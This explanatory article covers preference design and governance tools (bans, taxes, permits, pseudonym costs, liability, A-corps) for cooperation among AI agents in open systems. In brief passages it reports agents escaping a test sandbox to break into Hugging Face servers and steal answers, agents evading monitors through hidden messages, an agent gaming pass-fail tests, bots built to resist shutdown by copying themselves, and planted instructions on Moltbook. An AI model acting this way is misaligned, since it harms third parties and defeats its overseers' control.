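# Designing the preferences of AI agents for cooperation in open systems without a central authority

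## Open systems of AI agents and the cooperation problem

Preference design is the practice of choosing what an artificial agent tries to achieve so that its dealings with other agents turn out better. It draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, often on behalf of its owner, the person or organisation that deploys it. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, check the result and repeat. Such agents write code, answer customers and book travel, and a growing number deal with agents that belong to other owners. In these dealings, each agent can serve its own owner well and all the owners can still end up worse off than they needed to be.

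### Where agents of different owners meet

The severity of the cooperation problem depends partly on who can make rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. A company that runs every agent in its own claims-processing pipeline can change or switch off any of them. In a marketplace with shared rules, each member controls only its own agents, but the rules bind everyone and members can complain to an operator. On the open internet, agents meet over public infrastructure, and nobody vouches for the other agent. An open system is a setting of this last kind, where agents from different makers can join and leave freely and there is no central authority.

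Moltbook comes close to being an open system without a central authority. It is a Reddit-style discussion forum that opened on 28 January 2026 to AI agents only. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an agent registers with an API key (a string that identifies a program to a server), and linking it to a human operator is optional. The front page at one point showed a count of more than 2.8 million agents, which also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools. It is hard to establish how much of what they post is their own doing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, also stresses that the forum is very unlike a laboratory, with cryptocurrency speculation, attackers who plant hidden instructions for other agents to follow, and no experimental controls. Whoever runs the website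 has some authority, but did not build the agents and need not know whose they are.

A system is not open just because its agents have many owners. For a week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a classified-ads market among 69 of its employees, with an agent based on its Claude model trading for each of them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention, and that the employees then brought in the actual goods. This market was not open, because one organiser supplied every agent, wrote the rules and paid out the money.

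Fully open systems of agents are still new. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found hardly any that deliberately connected agents with one another. Consumers were moving faster, with tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents check in for flights and work through customer-service systems without a preset list of parties they may deal with. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had predicted in *Virtual Agent Economies* that, unless people designed it otherwise, a vast agent economy would emerge spontaneously and be closely tied to the human one. For now, much of the evidence on how such agents treat each other comes from games and simulations.

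### Two agents and a bad equilibrium

The simplest model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each then receives a material payoff, a number for what the agent or its owner actually gets, such as money, fish or computing time. The table lists the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
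|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant action. Two agents that both follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

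Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that switches to cooperation by itself drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is stable even though both agents would get 3 if they switched together. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can defect and go from 3 to 5. Nor are the two outcomes in which only one agent cooperates, because the cooperator can defect and go from 0 to 1.

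A selfish agent ignores the externality of its choice, which is the effect on others that it does not bear itself. Defecting on a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the other agent's by 3. Defecting on a defector raises the first agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 4. Social welfare, written W, is the sum of everyone's material payoffs. It falls from 6 under mutual cooperation to 5 when one agent defects and to 2 when both do. The exact numbers vary between papers, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses 4 where the table has 5, but defection is dominant as long as the payoffs stay in the same order.

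A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. People could always have done this, but it was too tedious until agents could do it for them.

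Agents can sustain cooperation when they play the game repeatedly. Two agents that keep meeting can each follow grim trigger, a rule under which an agent cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. With the payoffs above, an agent that defects earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, while continued cooperation earns 3 every round. Cooperation therefore holds if a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn against relying on this. Some games happen only once, repeated games have many equilibria besides the cooperative one, and in one model of agents on a social network, a gradual change in conditions caused all the agents to switch suddenly from cooperation to defection. Open systems weaken the mechanism further, because an agent can avoid retaliation by leaving and never meeting its partner again.

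Selfish agents may also miss a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained pairs of simple learning agents on the repeated game with these payoffs. Each round counted for nine-tenths as much as the one before it, well above the one-half that grim trigger needs, and the agents could see what both had done in the previous round. Those that learned by trial and error to raise their own payoff ended up always defecting and earned 1 a round.

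### Five agents and a lake

With more agents the same trouble appears in shared resources. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to see whether language-model agents could manage a common pool, and other researchers have reused its fishery since. Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, the catches happen at once, and the agents then see who took what and can talk it over. Whatever fish remain double in number, up to the limit. If S is the stock at the start of a month and H the total catch, the next month starts with

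min(100, 2 × (S − H)) tons.

Below 5 tons the lake collapses for good. A full run lasts 12 months.

The group can take 50 tons from a full lake, and the lake will be full again a month later. That is 10 tons per agent per month, or 120 over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average and nothing afterwards.

The fishery is less stark than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other four agents held to 10 tons whatever happened, even a selfish agent would do best to hold back until the last month, because it would get back two tons for each ton it left in the water. But if it expects the others to scramble for whatever is there, it can expect only a fifth of those two tons, or 0.4 tons, so it does better to take the one ton now. The other 1.6 tons, which go to the other agents, are the externality. In the twelfth month no agent has a reason to leave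 any fish, so selfish agents scramble. If they foresee that, they scramble in the eleventh month too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier month, despite the sixfold difference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also put learning agents into a version of this fishery. The selfish learners asked for more than 40 tons each from a full lake, emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons each. The twelve-month limit cannot explain this, since the agents trained as if the fishing could go on indefinitely. Agents that all followed the best common policy took 10 tons each from the full lake and finished with 120 tons each. Another group learned from the average catch of all the agents. Under favourable training settings, it averaged 113 tons per agent but split the catch unequally. Social welfare defined as a sum hardly reflects the difference between these last two outcomes, because it does not depend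 on how the catch is divided.

Language models are a different case, since nobody programs them to maximise their own catch. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen, and the best of them, GPT-4o, kept the shared resource from collapsing for the full year in 53% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Those models are long out of date, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer ones on a modified fishery in which each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. When the agents could talk but could not make binding rules, 72.5% of runs with a plentiful lake lasted all twelve rounds, and in 52.5% no agent starved. The five agents needed 35 tons a month from a lake that could supply 50, so scarcity did not cause the failures.

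Newcomers make cooperation harder, and an open system has to expect them. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that survived the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to cooperate.

### Choosing the players

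Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that builders of AI systems must specify what the system is to pursue. In chess or Go, the rules of the game determine the objective. Elsewhere, an objective that looks natural can have bad effects, as when a social-media feed that maximises positive feedback leaves society more polarised. One of Conitzer's examples is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two self-driving cars of the same make pass each other, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is the dominant strategy, yet both would do better if both drove defensively. With human drivers, an economist would take the preferences as fixed and look for a better traffic rule. The maker of the cars can also consider whether the cars should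 have those preferences.

An agent's preferences are the ranking of outcomes that it acts on. Game theorists write them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to maximize. A selfish agent's utility is its own material payoff, but a builder can choose a different utility function. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained agents on the average of the two payoffs. This changed the agents' utility but not the game's material payoffs. Mutual cooperation was now worth 3 to each agent, cooperation by only one of them 2.5 and mutual defection 1. Cooperating therefore gave an agent higher utility whether the other agent cooperated (3 versus 2.5) or defected (2.5 versus 1). These agents learned to always cooperate, and each received a material payoff of 3 a round.

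A utility function is an idealisation of a language-model agent's preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which models choose much as utility maximisers would, and other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. It adds that a builder who trains an agent towards a goal cannot be sure what the agent is optimising. Telling the agent what to want may also have little effect. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel with books, found that the underlying model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

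Agents with nearly the right preferences may still fail to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the service. Each agent's utility is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower number, or 2 for a tie. If both pick 7, each has a utility of 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both pick 6, each has 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. The agents keep undercutting each other until both pick 0, the only equilibrium. With a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7, their preferences are not close to perfectly aligned, but the result holds however many quality levels are added, so the bonus can be arbitrarily small relative to what is at stake.

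Preference design changes the players, whereas more familiar remedies such as bans and taxes change the game. For example, a fine of 3 on every defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2, and on a defector from 1 to −2, so selfish agents cooperate. A builder could instead give an agent a utility function that subtracts 3 whenever that agent defects. The agent would weigh the same numbers and make the same choice, with no money changing hands. But a fine applies to every agent within the collector's reach, whoever built it, while a designed preference governs only the agent that has it. When that agent meets a selfish one, it cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish agent defects and gets 5.

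Hammond and colleagues doubt that modifying agents' objectives will help much where private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. Owners can choose preferences for their own advantage as easily as for the common good. Hadfield and Koh describe a two-stage game in which people first pick their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain over a surplus. An agent that cares less about reaching a deal can hold out for a bigger share. They write that if every owner picks such an agent, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

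## What bans and corrective taxes need in order to work

Governments and platforms usually deal with harmful choices by forbidding them or charging for them. Both remedies can work on selfish agents, so they don't require owners to choose kind preferences, but they do require an authority that can enforce them. To enforce a ban, the authority must define the forbidden act, detect it and shut out whoever commits it. A corrective (or Pigouvian) tax is a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. To levy one, the authority must measure the harm, attribute it to a particular agent and collect the money.

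### Bans

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example where a ban helps. They study the agent-design game, in which owners choose which agents to deploy before the agents interact, knowing that they will. In the example, two owners need agents to bargain over a contract. Each picks an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second owner can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but also gives the second owner a larger share. Without a ban, both owners pick the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If a platform forbids the tool, both still pick the cheap model, but the first owner gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, for a total of 8.47.

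The second owner loses 0.05 under this ban and could recover it by secretly using the tool, so someone has to check for violations. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider such restrictions feasible where a platform directly controls the tools and interfaces that agents use, as when a trading venue refuses order types that help manipulators. They warn that elsewhere a ban may block legitimate uses or push people to get around it. On the open internet, an agent that cannot get a tool from one service can often get it from another, or its owner can supply it.

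Harmful conduct is often harder to define than a named tool. An assistant that books two restaurants for the same evening may be hoarding tables or arranging dinner for two groups. A rule that cannot distinguish between these cases is an incomplete contract, and it can leave a loss of welfare no matter how strictly the authority enforces it.

A ban's effect depends more on detection and punishment than on its wording. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents run competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Such firms can raise profits by quietly dividing the market. In one condition, the agents' instructions included a ban on collusion. In another, software monitored the public market results, opened a case when it found evidence of coordination, and imposed penalties from a published schedule.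 With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. The written ban did not reliably reduce this rate, while the enforced penalties cut it to 5.6%.

Enforcement was easy in this experiment because the enforcer watched two known firms in one market, and neither could leave and come back under another name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research on what makes enforcement harder elsewhere, including agents that change identity, coordinate through hidden messages or adapt to the monitoring. An enforcer also has to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. An operator can shut out an offender by closing its account, but in an open system the same agent can open another.

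### A tax on defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a corrective tax charges a defector what its choice costs the other agent, which is 3 if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects. That leaves these payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

With the tax, defecting lowers an agent's payoff from 3 to 2 if the other cooperates, and from 0 to −3 if the other defects, so cooperation is now the dominant action. These losses of 1 and 3 equal the amounts by which the agent's defection reduces social welfare before tax. A selfish agent that is taxed for all the harm it does therefore makes the same choice as one that cares about total welfare.

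A cruder charge would work here. If defectors are certain to be charged more than 2, the most an agent can gain by defecting, selfish agents will cooperate and nobody will ever pay the charge. But somebody must be able to impose it. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025), a Pigouvian tax requires a central authority that knows enough to price the harm fairly accurately and can make the agents responsible pay.

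Simulations show what taxes can do when both conditions hold. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained a tax planner by trial and error alongside the agents it taxed. At every step, the planner observes the whole state of the game and every agent's action, then sets a tax rate and an allowance for each agent. Its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. In one game, two agents try to leave a room. One must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can open the door and gain 10. Ordinary selfish learners failed because each avoided pulling the lever. With the planner, the agents reached the best possible total of 9 in a single step. The planner used a tax on the agent that left to reward the one that pulled the lever.

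In a harder game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody clears waste, which earns nothing. With five agents and a planner, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time and two only picked apples. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and subsidised the cleaner. The software applied all these taxes by adding to or subtracting from the rewards the agents learned from, so no agent could hide an action, refuse to pay or leave. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.

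A planner may also have to keep intervening to sustain cooperation. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built a planner that observed learning agents' actions and gave out rewards and punishments. This led the agents to cooperate in games where they would otherwise mostly have defected. In some of the games they kept cooperating after the planner was removed, while in others they needed continued intervention, although the incentives required became smaller over time.

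Taxes have limits even for a planner that sees every action. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) models agents that care first about reaching a goal and only then about keeping costs down. No tax, however large, will make such an agent give up its goal. Two robots whose only goal is never to crash will pick apples if the planner taxes everything else, but no tax or payment could make them crash. The paper also proves that taxes that vary with what has happened so far can achieve things that fixed taxes cannot. Deciding whether some tax makes the planner's objective hold in at least one equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case computing time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the problem.

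### Measuring the harm

Harm is harder to measure in the fishery than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a table lists the payoffs. The first 50 tons that the agents take from a full lake do not reduce next month's stock, but each further ton reduces it by two tons. The right tax on an agent's eleventh ton is therefore zero if the others catch little enough to keep the total within 50 tons, and substantial otherwise. To set this tax correctly, an authority would have to know the stock and every agent's catch. A flat charge per ton would penalise harmless fishing.

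The harm done in real interactions can rarely be counted directly. In the simulation in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), nobody can observe whether an interaction between two agents was beneficial or harmful. The software estimates the probability of harm from indirect signs, such as progress on the task, the amount of rework and how often a checker rejected the result. It multiplies this probability by an assumed size of the harm and can charge the agents any share of the product.

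Charging the full amount cut total welfare from +262 to −67 and left accepted interactions as likely to be harmful as before. The agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge lowered their payoffs without changing their behavior. Part of the drop is probably harm that the first total left out, because the model counts harm to others in an agent's payoff only to the extent that the agent pays for it. The result is therefore weak evidence against taxing agents that can learn. Aiersilan and Savitt cite companion experiments in which a charge combined with adaptive mechanisms reduced harm and raised welfare. A more serious problem for a tax is that agents may learn to avoid it by reducing the harm that is measured rather than the harm they cause. Aiersilan and Savitt describe an agent that kept cutting its own costs and passed every pass-or-fail test while the quality of its work declined.

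Governments face the same difficulty even with AI companies, which are far easier to observe than individual agents. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) note that the cost of one more unit of harm is often unknown and varies from place to place, in which case a uniform tax rate can serve as a second-best substitute. They add that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for a tax because a price suggests that some violation is acceptable.

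When an agent chooses for a person, it also becomes harder to infer from the outcome what that person gained or lost. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies an income tax on people whose AI agents decide how much those people work. The government may see exactly how incomes respond to the tax and still be unable to tell whether the response leaves people better or worse off, because it cannot see how the agents turned people's wishes into choices. In tests of five models given conflicting objectives, one mostly chose the option that scored best for the user, while others moved towards more or less work. The paper covers only income tax, but an authority that estimated harm from agents' behaviour could misjudge it for the same reason.

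### Catching the defector and collecting the fine

An authority that knows the size of a harm must still find out who caused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that misreads a vendor's page and places forty bad orders before anyone checks. The vendor wrote the page, a retrieval system let it through, the model followed it, someone had given the agent authority to order, and a slow review let the error repeat. According to the work, any liability rule first requires a record that links decisions to actions. A manager can require such a record within one company. In an open system, five different parties may control these steps, and nobody can require them all to keep logs or share them.

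Imperfect detection raises the fine an authority needs. If it catches a share p of defections and fines each by F, a selfish agent compares its gain of 2 with an expected fine of p × F. The fine deters it only if

F > 2 / p.

If the authority catches every defection, a fine above 2 is enough to deter it. If it catches only 5% of defections, the fine must exceed 40, eight times the highest payoff in the game. An agent with only 10 to lose faces an expected fine of at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however large the announced fine, so it still gains 1.5 on average by defecting on a cooperator. To deter this agent, the authority would have to catch more than 20% of defections.

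Large fines also hurt honest agents if the authority sometimes fines them by mistake. Suppose it catches 5% of defectors and wrongly fines 1% of cooperators. Defecting then raises an agent's chance of a fine by only four percentage points, so the fine must exceed 50 to deter it. An agent then loses at least 0.5 on average to wrongful fines each time it cooperates, and some owners may keep their agents out of the system.

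An authority might try to avoid collecting taxes by rewarding good choices instead. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which the rewards cost nothing. Two owners each choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, they get 5 and 3, and if both choose the structured format, they get 3 and 5. If their choices differ, both get −2. A mediator promises 8 to any owner that chooses language when the other does not. Language is now the better choice for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

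But the owners must believe that the mediator has the 8 and would pay it. Madmon and Tennenholtz think payments are plausible on commercial platforms that already charge per use, because the operator can adjust its prices. They write that open-source agent frameworks and decentralised systems often have no central authority that could impose or enforce payments.

### Cheap identities

An agent that can replace its identity can avoid a fine even after an authority catches it. Let c be the agent's total loss from starting again, including registration, any forfeited deposit and the value of a good reputation. If the fine exceeds c, a selfish agent will return under a new identity, so the effective penalty is at most c. If c is 1, even certain detection will not deter an agent that gains 2 by defecting. If the authority catches 5% of defections, c must exceed 40 to deter that agent. A ban has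 the same limit, because a banned agent loses only c by returning. On a forum such as Moltbook, where an agent can register without a link to a human, c may be close to zero.

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) analyses a large population whose members meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see each identity's past actions. If identities are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If new identities are free, a player can defect, then return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

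The players can prevent this if established players sometimes defect on newcomers, who cooperate anyway. Every established player then has something to lose. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, established players have to defect on newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. With a fifth replaced each round, it falls to about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The loss is modest, but their model assumes a complete public record of everyone's conduct, which few open systems have.

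An entry fee would replace the dues with money, but the same fee burdens the poor more than the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players care about a unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. To keep the wealthy from defecting and then paying to enter again, the fee must exceed 100. A poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from its whole stay, so it will not join. A company with thousands of agents and a person with one might differ in a similar way. A deposit that only offenders forfeit would be fairer, but a central authority would have to decide who has offended.

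Friedman and Resnick propose an identity that each person can obtain only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks that the applicant has not had one before, which stops defectors from starting afresh. A cryptographic signature protects privacy by preventing the intermediary from learning which identity the applicant then uses. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to tie each application to a distinct person or organisation, since software can make any number of copies of itself. It could not do this for an agent with no accountable owner.

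### Bargaining and permits

The economist Ronald Coase suggested that the parties to a harm could bargain over it themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent loses 3 when its partner defects on it, while the partner gains only 2, so both can gain from a deal. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 but owes 2.5, so it ends up with 2.5 instead of 3. If the other agent defects, cooperating brings 2.5 and defecting only 1. The payments therefore make cooperating the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, and no planner has to measure the harm.

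Language models can use such deals. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. All six defected in a single round with no added arrangement. Of the four arrangements tested, the most effective were contracts with payments that depended on each agent's actions, and mediators that acted for any agent willing to delegate its choice. Repeated play helped far less when partners kept changing. In the contract experiments, the game itself enforced the agreed payments. Without that enforcement, an agent dealing with strangers in an open system can accept the deal, defect and keep the 2.5.

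Tradable permits extend the idea to larger groups. An authority caps the total harm, issues permits up to the cap and lets agents trade them, so that the permits go to whoever values them most. Ng and colleagues explain that trading then sets the price of the harm, so no authority has to know it. They add that the result is efficient if the permits are completely allocated and trading costs nothing. For the fishery, the authority could issue 50 one-ton permits a month. But somebody must choose that cap, decide who gets the permits at the start and stop agents from fishing without one. Otherwise, a newcomer without a permit could take the fish that the others gave up.

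The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, also covered in Ng and colleagues' survey, gets round the measurement problem by asking each agent how much it values every possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the amount by which its participation reduced the total value for the others. In an auction for a single item with bids of 10, 7 and 3, the highest bidder wins and pays 7, because the item would otherwise have gone to someone who valued it at 7. No agent can gain by misreporting its values. However, the mechanism still needs a central authority to gather the reports, carry out the chosen outcome and collect the payments, and it does not account for harm to anyone who did not take part.

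### Partial authorities

A system with no overall authority may still contain bodies with authority over parts of it. Platforms can close accounts and hold deposits, payment firms can refuse or reverse transfers, and companies that rent out computing power can cut off customers. Governments can already tax and audit the firms involved. These bodies can make bans and taxes work where the harm passes through something they control and it would be hard for the agent to go elsewhere.

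Platforms come closest to meeting these conditions. One measure in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation requires each agent to deposit a stake before taking part and to forfeit some of it for a violation. This solves the collection problem and makes a new identity more expensive. The size of the deposit needed still depends on how often the platform detects violations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a platform that catches half of all defections and takes the whole deposit each time needs a deposit of just over 4. If it catches only 5%, it needs more than 40, and most agents would have little reason to deposit that much for a game that pays 3 a round.

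Payment firms are well placed to deal with fraud in a sale because the money passes through them. They can do little about an agent that overloads a free service or books every restaurant table in town, since these actions may involve no payment. Computing providers can meter how much an agent runs, so a charge on computing would discourage harms that grow with volume, such as floods of requests. The charge would hardly affect the choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting takes no more computing than cooperating. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on the use of outside models could encourage companies to develop their own, and that a tax on data centres could move the work to another jurisdiction. A charge collected by computing providers would also miss owners who run downloaded models on their own hardware.

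Faivre and Cen see it as a major advantage that tax offices, unlike new regulators, already have staff, auditors and legal powers. Tax offices can collect from an AI agent's owner if the owner is a company registered in their country. Even then, legislators must decide whether the tax should fall on the model's developer, the business that deploys it or the owner of the data centre. Firms may also relabel what they do to avoid being defined as an AI company or as carrying out an AI activity.

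Partial authorities are weakest where agents cross from one service to another. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that strict protocols for credentials, registration and monitoring may be necessary when outside agents deal with agents in a local market. Such protocols would let one platform act on what another had learned about an agent, if enough platforms turned unregistered agents away. But the platforms would face a social dilemma of their own, because a platform that admits unregistered agents gains their business while some of the harm they do falls on other platforms' users.

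## AI agents that cannot be traced to a responsible party

A platform or tax office can act against an agent only if it can reach the agent or someone responsible for it. An agent is untraceable if nobody can in practice tie its actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call such agents "untethered" in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026). Because the definition depends on what courts and investigators can find out, an untraceable agent may still have an owner who secretly takes its profits.

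### How an agent loses its owner

The best-known recent case of AI agents breaking the law occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work, so it was the obvious company to sue. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that later attacks may be harder to attribute, because a malicious owner could hide its involvement or an agent with no owner could run itself on poorly monitored machines.

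People already release agents deliberately. According to Cowen and Pearson, some platforms let people create agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch, hold cryptocurrency and copy themselves when somebody tries to stop them. They also say that thousands of people have released bots built on OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind many of Moltbook's agents. But they give no example of investigators failing to find the person behind such a bot after it did serious harm.

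Owners may have a financial motive for making an agent untraceable. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a tax-filing program that collects fees through an anonymous cryptocurrency address and secretly passes them to its creator. The program pays no tax, so it can undercut competitors that do, and if it makes a costly mistake, the customer has no one to sue. Agents can also become untraceable through carelessness, when an owner loses track of one that carries no identifying information.

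Most of the other ways an agent could end up without an accountable owner are still hypothetical. An owner could die or disappear while the agent still has money to pay for computing. The agent could operate from a country such as North Korea, where foreign courts cannot reach it. The owner on paper could be a shell company with no assets. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows a company with no people in it. Someone would form a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw as its last member. Under a widely used model statute, such a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Fagan thinks the founders can override that rule by agreement, but is unsure whether the company could lawfully continue.

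Long chains of sub-agents are already technically possible. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. The paper illustrates the legal problem with a fictional case set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the one that authorised the connection.

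California's AB 316 stops people from escaping responsibility by blaming an AI system's autonomy. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this does not settle how to divide liability among developers whose agents combined without human approval. Legislators could make each developer liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. All three rules require someone to know whose agents took part, and even perfect logs cannot establish that unless each agent has a verifiable identity. Open models complicate this further, because one person can fine-tune a model that another released, or merge it with a third person's.

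### Why liability fails

Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center has applied five legal doctrines to AI agents. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, all five fail when nobody can identify the developer or the deployer. Negligence law requires a person who was careless, product liability requires a maker or seller, and agency law requires someone on whose behalf the agent acted. Enterprise liability requires a business to hold responsible. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove fault but still has to name a defendant.

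Suppose that the law let victims sue the agent itself. They would then meet what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem: liability deters an actor only up to the value of the assets that a court can seize. Let H be the harm from an accident and A the agent's seizable assets. After an accident, the agent pays the smaller of the two, min(A, H). If a precaution costs k and lowers the chance of an accident by d, a selfish agent takes it only if

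k < d × min(A, H).

If an accident would do $100 of harm and a $3 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 5%, the precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5 of harm on average. An agent with $100 in assets would take it, because it also saves that agent $5 in expected liability. An agent with $40 can lose only $40, so the precaution saves it 0.05 × $40 = $2, and it takes the risk instead. The precaution pays off financially only for agents with more than $60. An agent with nothing to seize has no financial reason to take even a precaution that costs a penny. Cowen and Pearson note that AI agents cannot legally hold assets, so all of them are currently in this position. Agents that hold cryptocurrency may have plenty of money in practice, but a court can seize the money only if it can find and reach it.

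It is also unclear what a court would punish. Cowen and Pearson describe an agent as a script that repeatedly calls a language model. One script can call several models, and many scripts can call the same one, each with its own memory and instructions. Fining one copy may not affect whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an agent's actions to a human who may be liable. "Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another, as a stable unit with its own goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did wrong. They consider thin identity insufficient because agents will make many decisions that no human sees or could have prevented.

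### Registration and legal form

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The government would issue each A-corp a secret digital key, and an action would count as the corporation's only if it carried a certificate made with that key. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could grant other agents narrower permissions. A public registry would show who owned the corporation, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

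Their argument about thick identity rests on the agents' need for resources, above all computing power. The A-corp holds those resources, so an agent that shares control with another whose goals differ may lose them. Agents would therefore share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps whose controlling agents had conflicting goals would run out of money and dissolve. The law would not have to decide in advance what counts as one agent, because the surviving corporations would behave like single actors.

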